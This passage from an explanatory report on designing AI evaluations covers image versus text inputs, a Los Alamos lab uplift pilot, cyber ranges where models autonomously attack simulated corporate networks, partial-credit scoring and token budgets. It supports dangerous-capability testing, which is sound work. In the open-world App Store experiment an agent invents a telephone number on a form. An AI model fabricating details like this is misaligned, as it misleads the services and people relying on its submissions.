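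How an agent controls a computer can change its score far more than this. Gao and colleagues had some agents type commands and others use a mouse and keyboard while looking at the screen. All seven models scored lower with the mouse. Claude Opus 5 went from 48.6 to 40.5 out of 100, GPT-5.6 Sol from 47.9 to 28.6, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 48.3 to 2.0. The two groups had different tasks, so the interface may not explain the whole gap. Still, an evaluator who tested DeepSeek's model only with a mouse would have concluded that it could do almost no engineering, even though it nearly matched the top model at the command line.

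### The same content as text and as images

Replacing words with pictures usually makes a question harder for a model. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" with images in 1,516 multiple-choice questions. All 42 models did worse, losing between 4.2 and 47.4 percentage points, with an average loss of 19.6. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the others.

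Adding blank images to the original text hardly changed accuracy, so the extra length did not cause the loss. Replacing each word with a picture of the written word reduced accuracy much less than replacing it with a picture of the object, so most of the loss came from difficulty recognising what the pictures showed. People could usually recognise them, since two annotators identified the intended word in 92% and 89% of a sample.

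The average loss of 19.6 points is probably larger than the loss on ordinary questions. Hua and colleagues kept only questions that a filtering model answered correctly in text but got wrong without the key words. This selects questions that are easy to answer in text and depend heavily on the pictures. The selection suits a test of whether the gap exists, but it makes the average a poor correction factor for another benchmark.

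A builder can also present the full text of a question as an image. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this with seven models in *Reading, Not Thinking* and found that the font alone could change accuracy by up to 47 points. Imitation handwriting lowered accuracy the most. Most models coped with images at half the original resolution but did much worse at lower resolutions.

With realistic documents, models sometimes scored higher from images than from text. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% from the extracted text and 77.3% from images of the pages. On questions about Wikipedia articles, it scored 97.5% from text and 71.7% from images. Sun and colleagues think models benefit from having seen many real PDF pages in training. A single figure for how much worse a model is with images would therefore be misleading. A builder who expects users to send photographs of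 a screen or a notebook should test with such photographs, since neat black text on a white background may give a different result.

### Questions that need images

A text-only evaluation can leave out much of what a benchmark tests. In the July 2026 version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, 172 of the 279 questions require an image. Each question presents four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others.

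Reflection AI used only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that have no images. Beam scored 52%, the best of the 13 models compared scored 56.4%, and human experts scored 21.1%. The company warns that these results do not describe performance on the complete test. A model that gets 52% of the text questions right could score anywhere from about 20% to 82% on the complete test, depending on how many image questions it answers correctly.

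The marking rule explains much of why the experts' score looks poor for people who do this work. If a question has seven statements and an expert judges each one correctly 80% of the time, the expert gets the whole question right 21% of the time (0.8⁷). A model would need to judge 91% of the statements correctly to reach 52%. On these assumptions, the model's 31-point lead on the test corresponds to an 11-point lead on each statement.

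Leaving out the image questions is reasonable for a text-only model, but if the model accepts images, it removes much of what a novice would want to ask. Someone whose experiment has failed can photograph the result more easily than describe it.

### Screenshots and structured descriptions

An agent that operates a computer can receive a screenshot or an accessibility tree, the structured list of buttons, fields and labels that software provides for screen readers. The tree gives the agent names and positions that it would otherwise have to work out from the screenshot.

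In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone, first with screenshots alone and then with an accessibility tree as well. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini both scored 26% with screenshots alone. With the tree added, Claude Opus 4.6 rose to 52% and GPT-5.4 Mini fell to 16%. The tree added about 3,100 tokens at every step, which Jang and colleagues suspect was more than the smaller model could use.

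In the same experiment, agents that received the tree also got extra actions, including a command that opens an app directly. Of the 26 tasks that Opus failed with screenshots and passed with the tree, about 70% involved trouble with the home screen or with switching apps, which that command avoids. A third group with screenshots and the extra actions would have shown how much of the improvement came from the tree itself. Jang and colleagues note that the tree comes from a developer tool that an ordinary phone assistant cannot use, so they treat the higher score as an upper bound.

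The benefit varies in other settings. In *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark of business software, agents did best with both forms of input and worst with screenshots alone. When Gao and colleagues added accessibility trees to screenshots of engineering software, Kimi K3 improved, GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed and Gemini 3.7 Flash got worse. All three needed fewer steps, but the cost rose by 51% to 148%. The tree may have helped less there because finding the right button is only a small part of engineering work.

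Trees are also often incomplete. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) reports that in the newer of two datasets used to train agents, about 43% of the screen elements that need a description have none. For input controls, the figure is 73%. *EntWorld* describes the same problem in older business software. An agent that relies only on the tree may therefore fail because a programmer left out a label.

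Partly for this reason, *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark covering several operating systems, uses screenshots for its main results and keeps trees as an option. Every platform provides screenshots, so using them makes comparisons across platforms fairer. A builder who wants to measure the most a model can do should also try the tree and report both scores, since nobody can predict which input will suit a new model.

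Where the agent finds its information also affects its score. In some of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to build a part from a drawing. Putting the drawing in the instructions, so that the agent no longer had to find and open the file with a mouse, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 15.0 to 31.7, even though the drawing and the engineering problem stayed the same.

### Interface trouble in the Los Alamos pilot

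People can have as much trouble with an interface as agents do. While designing their pilot, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that worked with video, voice and text, expecting spoken and visual guidance to suit beginners. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, volunteers found the interface distracting and mostly went back to reading text. Some complained that the assistant interrupted them with questions or that its voice was annoying, and some struggled to point the camera at their work. The assistant also repeatedly told people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

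The researchers therefore dropped video and voice before the final comparison, in which ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet and type questions to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the AI and one without it completed all three days of work. After a second attempt, four people with the AI and three without it had done so. Laboratory analysis confirmed that three people with the AI and two without it had produced the protein.

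A difference of one person in groups of five gives almost no information about the size of the uplift. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to write another prompt, so the results do not show what the participants could have done alone. The design runs are more instructive because they revealed problems with the camera and the interruptions. These problems might have led a trial with the original interface to find no uplift, even if the model's advice had been sound.

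The pilot also can't show that text is better than video, because the researchers changed the model and the interface together, and either change could have removed the red-button errors. Participants still complained that o1's long answers slowed them down. The researchers expect video and voice to become essential to a useful laboratory assistant, so a newer model with a smoother interface would be worth testing separately. They also propose recording where AI helps or misleads people in large trials. Those moments would become text, audio and video tasks for later models, so the benchmark would at least be based on problems that real novices had.

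### Simulated and physical tests

In a human uplift trial, the participant does the physical work. If the threat model involves an AI system controlling a robot, the evaluation's builder must choose between a simulation and a real machine. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) defines physical AI as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. A test that requires only a written plan leaves out that feedback, because the model never has to respond when a tube slips or a reading changes.

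A simulated test can include feedback, and its builder can start every run from the same state, change one condition at a time and let the model make mistakes that would break equipment or hurt someone in a physical test. A success shows that the model can choose suitable actions under the simulator's rules. If the simulated gripper never slips, the test cannot show whether the model would recover from a slip. A failure is ambiguous because the simulator may have handled a reasonable action wrongly.

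A real-robot test shows whether the whole system, including the cameras, motors and control software, can do the task on that equipment. It is weaker evidence about other robots or rooms. Failures may come from a worn part or a slow connection, so anyone using the test to study the model needs to record the state of the hardware.

Real tests are also slow, so evaluators can do fewer runs and the results are less precise. A thousand simulated runs with 900 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 92%, while 20 runs on a real robot with 18 successes give an interval of about 68% to 99%. However, the narrower interval applies only to performance in the simulator, and more simulated runs would not show how well the simulator matches reality.

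A sensible design runs many tasks in simulation and repeats a random sample of them on the real robot. If the same tasks tend to succeed in both, the simulation can serve as a quick test of later models that use the same robot. If the real success rate is much lower, the builder should treat the simulated score as evidence of planning ability only. Even one success on the real robot refutes the claim that the system cannot do the task at all.

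### Finding out where a failure lies

When a model fails a task that involves images or actions, the score does not show whether it misread the input, reasoned badly or could not carry out its decision. To find out, the evaluator can replace the image with a correct description written by a person and run the task again. If the model now succeeds, the image was probably the obstacle. If it still fails, the evaluator asks it to state its next step in words. A wrong step suggests that the model reasoned badly, while a correct step that it cannot carry out suggests that the problem is in acting.

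Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks when given photographs and 65 when given correct descriptions instead. In 20 of the remaining 35, it names the right step but clicks the wrong control. Better image processing might then let it complete about 25 more tasks, and a better way of operating the controls might add about 20. The last 15 need better reasoning.

The description must contain observations and leave out conclusions. "The liquid is cloudy and the cells have come loose" is a fair substitute for a photograph, but "the culture is contaminated" states the diagnosis. The available actions, tools and budget must also stay the same, or the comparison will have the same problem as the simulated iPhone comparison. The evaluator should run both versions several times. When Gao and colleagues put the drawings into the instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score doubled, but the model failed five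 tasks it had solved before.

Success with a description does not prove that the model misread the image. Sun and colleagues found that models given only an image wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter and often skipped the working. They separated the two problems by having each model first copy out the text in the image, then solve the problem from its own copy in a new run. These are the results for school mathematics problems:

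| Model | Typed text | Image of the text | Model's own copy of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |

Qwen3-VL-8B could evidently read the problems, since it solved nearly all of them from its own copy, but it failed to work through them when they arrived as images. An evaluator who compared only the first two columns would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't read them. GPT-5.2 had no trouble with the images but did much worse from its own copy, so copying can also introduce errors. The evaluator therefore needs all three conditions.

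The same procedure works for photographs if the model writes its own description first. If it succeeds from a person's description but fails from its own, it has probably missed something in the picture. How much that matters for safety depends on the threat actor. A trained microbiologist can make up for the model's weakness by describing a failed culture in a sentence, but a novice may not know which details matter and so may have to rely on the photograph.

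## Setting the scope: single skills, whole operations and coverage

An evaluation can test a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, or a whole operation, from the first look at a network to control of it. For an evaluation suite, a group of evaluations that a decision maker reads together, "scope" can also mean how many kinds of task the suite covers. Forty short puzzles may cover six branches of security without requiring a complete attack, while one simulated company network may require a complete attack on a single target.

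### From knowledge questions to whole networks

Cybersecurity evaluators have moved to longer and longer tasks as models have improved. Many now use a cyber range, a simulated computer network where they can safely test multi-step attacks.

| Task | What a success shows | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge question | The model knows the answer | Whether it could look the answer up or find it by experiment |
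| Capture-the-flag task | It can exploit one weakness when it knows there is one | Whether it could reach the same goal another way |
| Range with a planted route | It can link many steps on a network built to be breakable | Which skill it lacked, and whether a person could supply it |
| Hardened range with no planted route | It can find its own way through that network | Whether it could defeat weaker networks |

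Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score because finding the hidden text proves success. AISI began with tasks from public competitions and then built its own ranges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the competition tasks were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented a defender's monitoring. Irregular adds that many such tasks resemble riddles, which makes it hard to connect a score with a risk. The solver also knows that a solution exists, whereas a real attacker may spend days on a system with no usable flaw.

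A model that scores well on single skills may not be able to combine them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a benchmark of multi-stage operations, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or to fix errors they caused themselves. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate operational risk. However, the failures it describes suggest that these tests overestimate the risk, because a model that can do every step but cannot link them would achieve less on its own than its single-task scores imply. Those scores would understate the risk if the model could avoid a step it finds hard, or if a person linked the steps.

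### Partial credit in Cybench

Weak models fail almost every long task, so evaluation builders need a way to score partial progress. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) divides capture-the-flag tasks into subtasks, a series of questions that lead towards the hidden text. It uses 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions and measures difficulty by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

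They ran each task with and without the subtasks and calculated three scores. *Unguided performance* is 1 if the model solves the task without subtasks, and 0 otherwise. *Subtask-guided performance* is also 1 or 0, but the model receives the subtasks in order and only the last one counts. *Subtask performance* is the fraction of subtasks it solves. On a task with five subtasks, GPT-4o solved four, including the last, so its subtask-guided score was 1 and its subtask score was 0.8.

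Three of the eight models they tested each led on one of the scores:

| Model | Unguided | Guided | Subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

One task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so with guidance Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one fewer task and GPT-4o solved two more. Each model had only one attempt, and chance could explain both changes. The difference between o1-preview's scores is more informative, because it solved the largest share of subtasks but completed only four of the 40 tasks. Partial credit can therefore make a model look strong even though it rarely completes a task.

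The guided score represents a model working for someone who already understands the problem and can divide it up. The unguided score is the better measure when the user is a novice or the AI system acts without a human.

In 2024, no model solved an unguided task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Cybench is now saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives single-attempt success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic used 35 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure constraints. It no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the most capable models.

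### Milestones on AISI's cyber ranges

AISI gives partial credit on whole operations by counting the steps a model completes. Its cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

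AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, compares nine models on The Last Ones, going back to GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps but never finished the range. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. Those three attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across all ten, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could solve any of these tasks before April 2025.

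AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. The models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expects that a higher limit would have improved the results.

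A step count treats unequal steps as equal. The earlier checkpoint finished the 32-step range three times but never finished the seven-step one, Cooling Tower. It got stuck on the ordinary computing parts of that range, so its failure is little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. Evaluators who publish a step count should also report where the attempts ended.

The result can also depend on which total the evaluator divides by. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measures success by the number of machines an agent fully controls. In the better of two sessions on one network, the agent took over 11 machines, which was 85% of the 13 it had discovered but only about 55% of the about 20 on the network.

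### How small failure rates add up

Suppose an operation has n steps, a model succeeds at each with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the operation is pⁿ, and the average number of steps completed is p(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p). For 32 steps, this gives:

| Success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
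| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

A rise from 95% to 99% on a test of single skills looks minor and may be too small to detect, but it almost quadruples the chance of finishing a 32-step task.

The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which corresponds to about 97.6% success at each step and a 46% chance of finishing. It finished in three of ten attempts. A model with a true finishing rate of 46% would finish three or fewer times about a quarter of the time, so the formula could be right for The Last Ones. The formula fails badly for Cooling Tower, where the same per-step success rate would give an 84% chance of completing seven steps.

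Retries can raise the completion rate far above the formula's prediction. If a model detects its failures and gets a second, independent try at every step, per-step success rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the chance of completing 32 steps rises from 19% to 92%. Alternative routes also help. If two independent routes each have a 19% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 35%.

These gains shrink if the model has a weakness that affects every try. A model that cannot do a step will usually fail it again, and another route may need the same skill. A model that succeeds 98% of the time at 31 steps of an operation and never at the remaining one averages 95% per step but never completes the operation.

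Shared causes of failure can also make the completion rate higher than the formula predicts. Suppose a model misunderstands its instructions in one attempt out of twenty and fails every step of that attempt, but makes no mistakes in the other nineteen. Its success rate at each step is again 95%, and so is its chance of completing the whole operation. An average success rate of 95% per step is therefore compatible with any completion rate from zero to 95%.

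Steps also affect one another. An early success may reveal information that makes later steps easier, while an early mistake may leave the agent working from incorrect notes. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of several ranges, found that results varied widely between runs and that models struggled with long sequences of actions after breaking in. An estimate made by multiplying single-skill scores could be far too high or too low, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can complete an operation has to test the whole operation.

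### A hardened network with no planted route

Planting a weakness in a range guarantees that it has a solution, but makes the range easier to attack than a well-run network. AISI planted no attack route in its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

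This is stronger evidence than a success on The Last Ones, because the models had to find weaknesses that AISI had not put there. But they had one narrow goal, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI agents responded to the attack. It was small, and it lacked the cloud services, real users and outdated systems found in most companies. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start.

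How much the error matters depends on the threat model. An outside attacker would first have to get into the network, so the result overstates what the models showed about that step. The error matters less for the inside developer in the infrastructure example, who already has network access. AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately, which would give each threat model its own result.

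Removing the planted route makes partial credit harder to define, because there is no fixed list of steps. A builder could instead record how much the model controls at each point, such as the number of machines or its level of access.

Zero Energy still has no defender who reacts to the attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations of offensive skill should include active defenders. Adding them can reverse a result. In some of the tests in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI defenders stopped the attacker from capturing any flags. The Last Ones also has no penalty for setting off security alerts, so an attack that triggers them counts as much as one that doesn't. If the threat actor would face a competent security team, the builder should include one in the evaluation or describe the result as success against an unattended network.

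### Coverage, overlap and difficulty

Twelve successes on one network are much weaker evidence about other networks than about that one, so a suite needs to vary its tasks to support a broader claim. Irregular recommends varying the type of flaw, the programming language and the setting of the attack, because even code style or irrelevant information can change a model's success rate. A suite can cover one critical capability thoroughly or several more lightly. In the infrastructure example, lateral movement is the capability in the threshold, so a builder would start by testing it on many different networks.

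Adding benchmarks does not necessarily add coverage. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index, on which Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. An attacker must also find the flaw, and the index contains much less evidence about how well models do this.

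Some repetition is useful, however. Every task contains assumptions about how a model will approach it, so a capable model may fail one task and a weak model may pass another for reasons that have little to do with skill. Irregular therefore advises builders to make tasks overlap. Suppose a suite has one task for each of ten skills, and a model's true success rate is 5% on all of them. With five independent attempts per task, there is a 20% chance that the model will succeed at least twice on at least one task, giving an apparent success rate of 40% or more. Several tasks on the same skill would show whether this was luck. The tasks should differ in more than names and numbers, or they will share the same assumptions.

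A suite also needs tasks of varied difficulty. Easy tasks can show progress below the capability threshold, and a strong model's failure on one may reveal a fault in the test. Hard tasks keep the suite useful for longer. AISI's suite of narrow security tasks has only six that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite could not show how long a task would have to be before the model's success rate began to fall.

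A builder's difficulty labels may not match what is difficult for a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of security tasks that use real products. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy tasks and 15% of the Medium ones, so the Medium tasks were no harder for that model. They were harder for GPT-6 Astra, which solved 63% of the Easy tasks and 30% of the Medium ones. Labels based on human solving times are more objective but have the same limitation, because a task that is slow for people may be quick for a model.

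### An average that hides a dangerous strength

Irregular warns that it is difficult to turn the results of many evaluations into one score. The following results for two models on a ten-task suite are invented, and the tasks have equal weight:

| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering security questions | 90% | 80% |
| Finding flaws in websites | 60% | 45% |
| Finding flaws in compiled programs | 50% | 35% |
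| Breaking weak encryption | 55% | 40% |
| Analysing malicious software | 60% | 50% |
| Recovering deleted data | 65% | 50% |
| Writing deceptive messages | 70% | 55% |
| Gaining more control of one machine | 40% | 30% |
| Avoiding detection | 10% | 5% |
| Moving between machines in a network | 0% | 80% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **47%** |

Model A has the higher average and does better on nine tasks. But model B is much more worrying for the decision maker in the infrastructure example, because moving between machines is the skill the inside developer lacks. A rule that triggered stronger safeguards at an average of 50% would restrict model A but not model B.

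The right way to combine scores depends on how the skills work together in the threat model. If any one of several capabilities is enough to cause serious harm, the highest relevant score matters. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that either of two capabilities is sufficient to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If an attack needs every skill and the actor has none of them, the lowest score matters more. If the actor already has some of the skills, as the inside developer does, the builder can look only at the rest.

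Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely, as the calculation with ten 5% success rates shows. A builder can decide in advance to test a skill further after one high score, and to treat the threshold as crossed only if the result repeats. The average can still be useful for tracking general progress if the individual scores appear beside it.

### Quality, quantity and shelf life

With a fixed budget, an evaluation builder can write many simple tasks or a few elaborate ones. Irregular thinks that both extremes give very little information but that many options in between are reasonable. A large set of careless tasks may measure the wrong thing, and one excellent task provides little evidence about the rest of a capability.

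A benchmark can lose many tasks on inspection, as Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. Their example is CORE-Bench Hard, whose 45 tasks require agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. Once agents were scoring near the maximum, the researchers examined records of the agents' work and found 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks that could be solved by a shortcut. Weaker agents had not got far enough to encounter many of these problems. After repairs, removals and ten additions, the new version had 39 tasks.

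The researchers also built a suite of 19 tasks, mostly from fields outside the original benchmark. Two agents solved all 19, but the 95% confidence interval for such a result runs from 83% to 100%. More tasks would narrow the interval but would not fix flaws in the tasks themselves. If a hundred tasks all allowed the same shortcut, the score would be more precise but would still measure the wrong ability.

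Elaborate tasks can become outdated as quickly as simple ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), describes the same pattern in tests that their builders expected to stay difficult for years.

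A builder can get more use out of a range by making it easy to modify. Adding a defender, moving the starting point or closing the routes that models have found would take less work than building another network. A solved range can still show differences in how much effort models need. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time they finished an attempt, but the median cost was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

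### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers go further and use a few long, realistic tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-world evaluation" for long, messy, real-world tasks that people assess by studying a small number of runs in detail. These evaluations typically take place among real users or services, involve work that would take a person days or weeks, and allow people to help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the capability being tested. No single feature determines whether an evaluation is open-world, and some examples run in isolated environments.

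Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI agents can do. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on, so a high score may not carry over to real work. But an agent may also fail a task because it can't pass a website's check for human users, even though it could do the rest. With hundreds of tasks, evaluators don't have time to remove each such obstacle by hand, and giving every run a large budget would be too expensive.

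In their own experiment, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had to build an iPhone app and get it published in the App Store. They chose an easy app because they were more interested in the forms, certificates, privacy policy and review process than in the programming. The agent took about 45 minutes to build and submit a breathing-exercise app, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or infrastructure trouble and once because the agent had lost track of login details it had already received.

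The records included details that a pass mark would have left out. When Apple's form asked for a telephone number, the agent invented one. The published app also had a sound switch that did nothing, so Apple's approval was weak evidence of quality. Of the roughly $1,000 cost, only $25 was spent on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, the agent changed its checking method without being asked, and its running cost fell from $35 to $3 an hour.

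The main objection, which Kapoor and colleagues accept, is that others can't easily repeat or compare such evaluations. Apple's reviewers may respond differently next time, and a later agent may find an account of the experiment online. One success also doesn't show that an agent is reliable, since an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time will occasionally succeed on its first attempt. Single runs are unreliable for comparing agents too. If two agents each have a 50% chance of success and run once, half the time one will succeed and the other will fail, though they are equally capable.

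Publishing the records, as Kapoor and colleagues did, lets other researchers check what happened and whether an intervention did part of the agent's work, but it does not make the run repeatable. Open-world evaluations are therefore most useful for showing that something has become possible. Ranking models or estimating how often they succeed still requires repeated runs under fixed conditions.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities also cannot let an agent attack a company that has not agreed to it. As a partial substitute, FrontierCyber gives models a security objective on current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaw or prepared route. This keeps the difficulty of real products and lets evaluators verify the result, but it leaves out the employees, customers and security staff whom an attacker would meet in a working organisation.

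## Setting time limits and compute budgets

AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its 32-step network attack, more than a thousand times the 64,000 that evaluators typically allow for a question from Humanity's Last Exam. Evaluation designers have to choose the limit's unit as well as its size, because limits on time, turns, tokens and money can favour different models.

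### Clock time, turns, tokens and money

| Limit | What it holds constant | What can still differ between models |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | How long a run may last | Speed of the hardware and the service, and so the amount of work |
| Turns | How many times the model can respond | Length of each response and of the history the model rereads |
| Tokens | How much text the model reads and writes | Price, waiting time and the computing that tools use |
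| Money | Spending | Amount of work, which changes with prices |

A clock limit makes sense when the deadline is real. Otherwise, the drawback is that it measures the speed of equipment and services along with the model. In an hour, the same model can write 180,000 tokens on a service that generates 50 tokens a second and 360,000 on one that generates 100. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because services slow down in heavy traffic, though Anthropic did not formally measure this.

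Anthropic measured the effect of hardware by running one Claude model on TerminalBench 2.0 with six different allowances of memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement of the benchmark's specifications. Crashes caused some of the difference, but the extra resources also let the model use approaches that needed large software packages.

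Time limits on Terminal-Bench have become much looser. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a web digest of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, notes that slower services complete less work within a fixed time. GPT-5.4's score rose from 68.3% to 75.3% with four-hour limits and corrections to some tasks, so the extra time may explain only part of the increase. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and frontier models now rarely run out of time. Models with the same time limit can still use different amounts of compute. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole benchmark, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

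A turn limit does not depend on the speed of the service, but turns vary in length. An agent also typically rereads its history at every turn, so token use grows faster than the number of turns. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history, an agent reads 240,000 tokens over 15 turns and 930,000 over 30. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgements about scientific ideas, reports that raising the message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased token use more than proportionally.

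Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a step. In *FML-bench* (2026), which tests AI research agents, only running the task's validation command counts, so an agent can deliberate without limit between experiments without using up its budget.

Evaluations also define token budgets differently. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens equally. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which gives agents ten hours and 5 million tokens, counts an output token twice as heavily as a fresh input token. Cached input, which is text the service has already processed and stored, counts one-tenth as much as fresh input. Rereading the history therefore uses far less of a weighted budget than of an unweighted one, so two evaluations with a 5-million-token limit may allow very different amounts of work.

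The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts depending on the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could afford one run with Opus or 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A token budget also leaves out what the agent spends on tools. When METR (2026) had agents speed up the training of a small language model, experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) says that spending should ideally include all such costs. A budget in money can cover them, but prices change. A $100 limit may allow more work next year, so a higher score might partly reflect cheaper computing.

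Tokens are usually the best unit for comparing models over time, and money is better for representing a threat actor whose resources are known. Many evaluations set several limits at once. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026), for example, limits model calls, transcript length, running time and the amount of hidden information an agent may reveal. Evaluation designers should keep all but one of the limits loose enough that they rarely end a run. Otherwise it is hard to tell which limit the score reflects.

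### What larger budgets reveal

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether evaluations with typical budgets underestimate what models can do. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also reused AISI's data from two cyber evaluations: a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones. Those data covered ten models, which brought the total to twelve.

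The caps ranged from 5 million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam to 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. Most of these budgets exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so on the five main benchmarks the model replaced earlier turns with a summary it wrote whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. Models could submit repeatedly, and an attempt ended early if three submissions in a row were essentially the same.

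McFadyen and colleagues present the results as a cumulative success curve, which shows the average score that attempts had reached by the time they had used t tokens. Let sᵢ be the best score in attempt i, and κᵢ the number of tokens used when the model first reached it. On most of the benchmarks, sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The curve for N attempts is

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ, summed over the attempts with κᵢ ≤ t

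Suppose four attempts at a task are each capped at 10 million tokens. One succeeds after 1 million tokens, one after 3 million and one after 8 million, and the fourth fails. The estimated success rate is then 25% for budgets from 1 million tokens, 50% from 3 million and 75% from 8 million. One set of long runs therefore gives an estimate for every smaller budget.

However, the estimate for a smaller budget is imperfect. METR points out that a person who expects to work for a day uses a different strategy from one who expects to work for a week, and a model might do the same. The curve also cannot fall, because a correct answer still counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one.

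To see whether a curve is still rising at the cap, McFadyen and colleagues calculate a growth rate from the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

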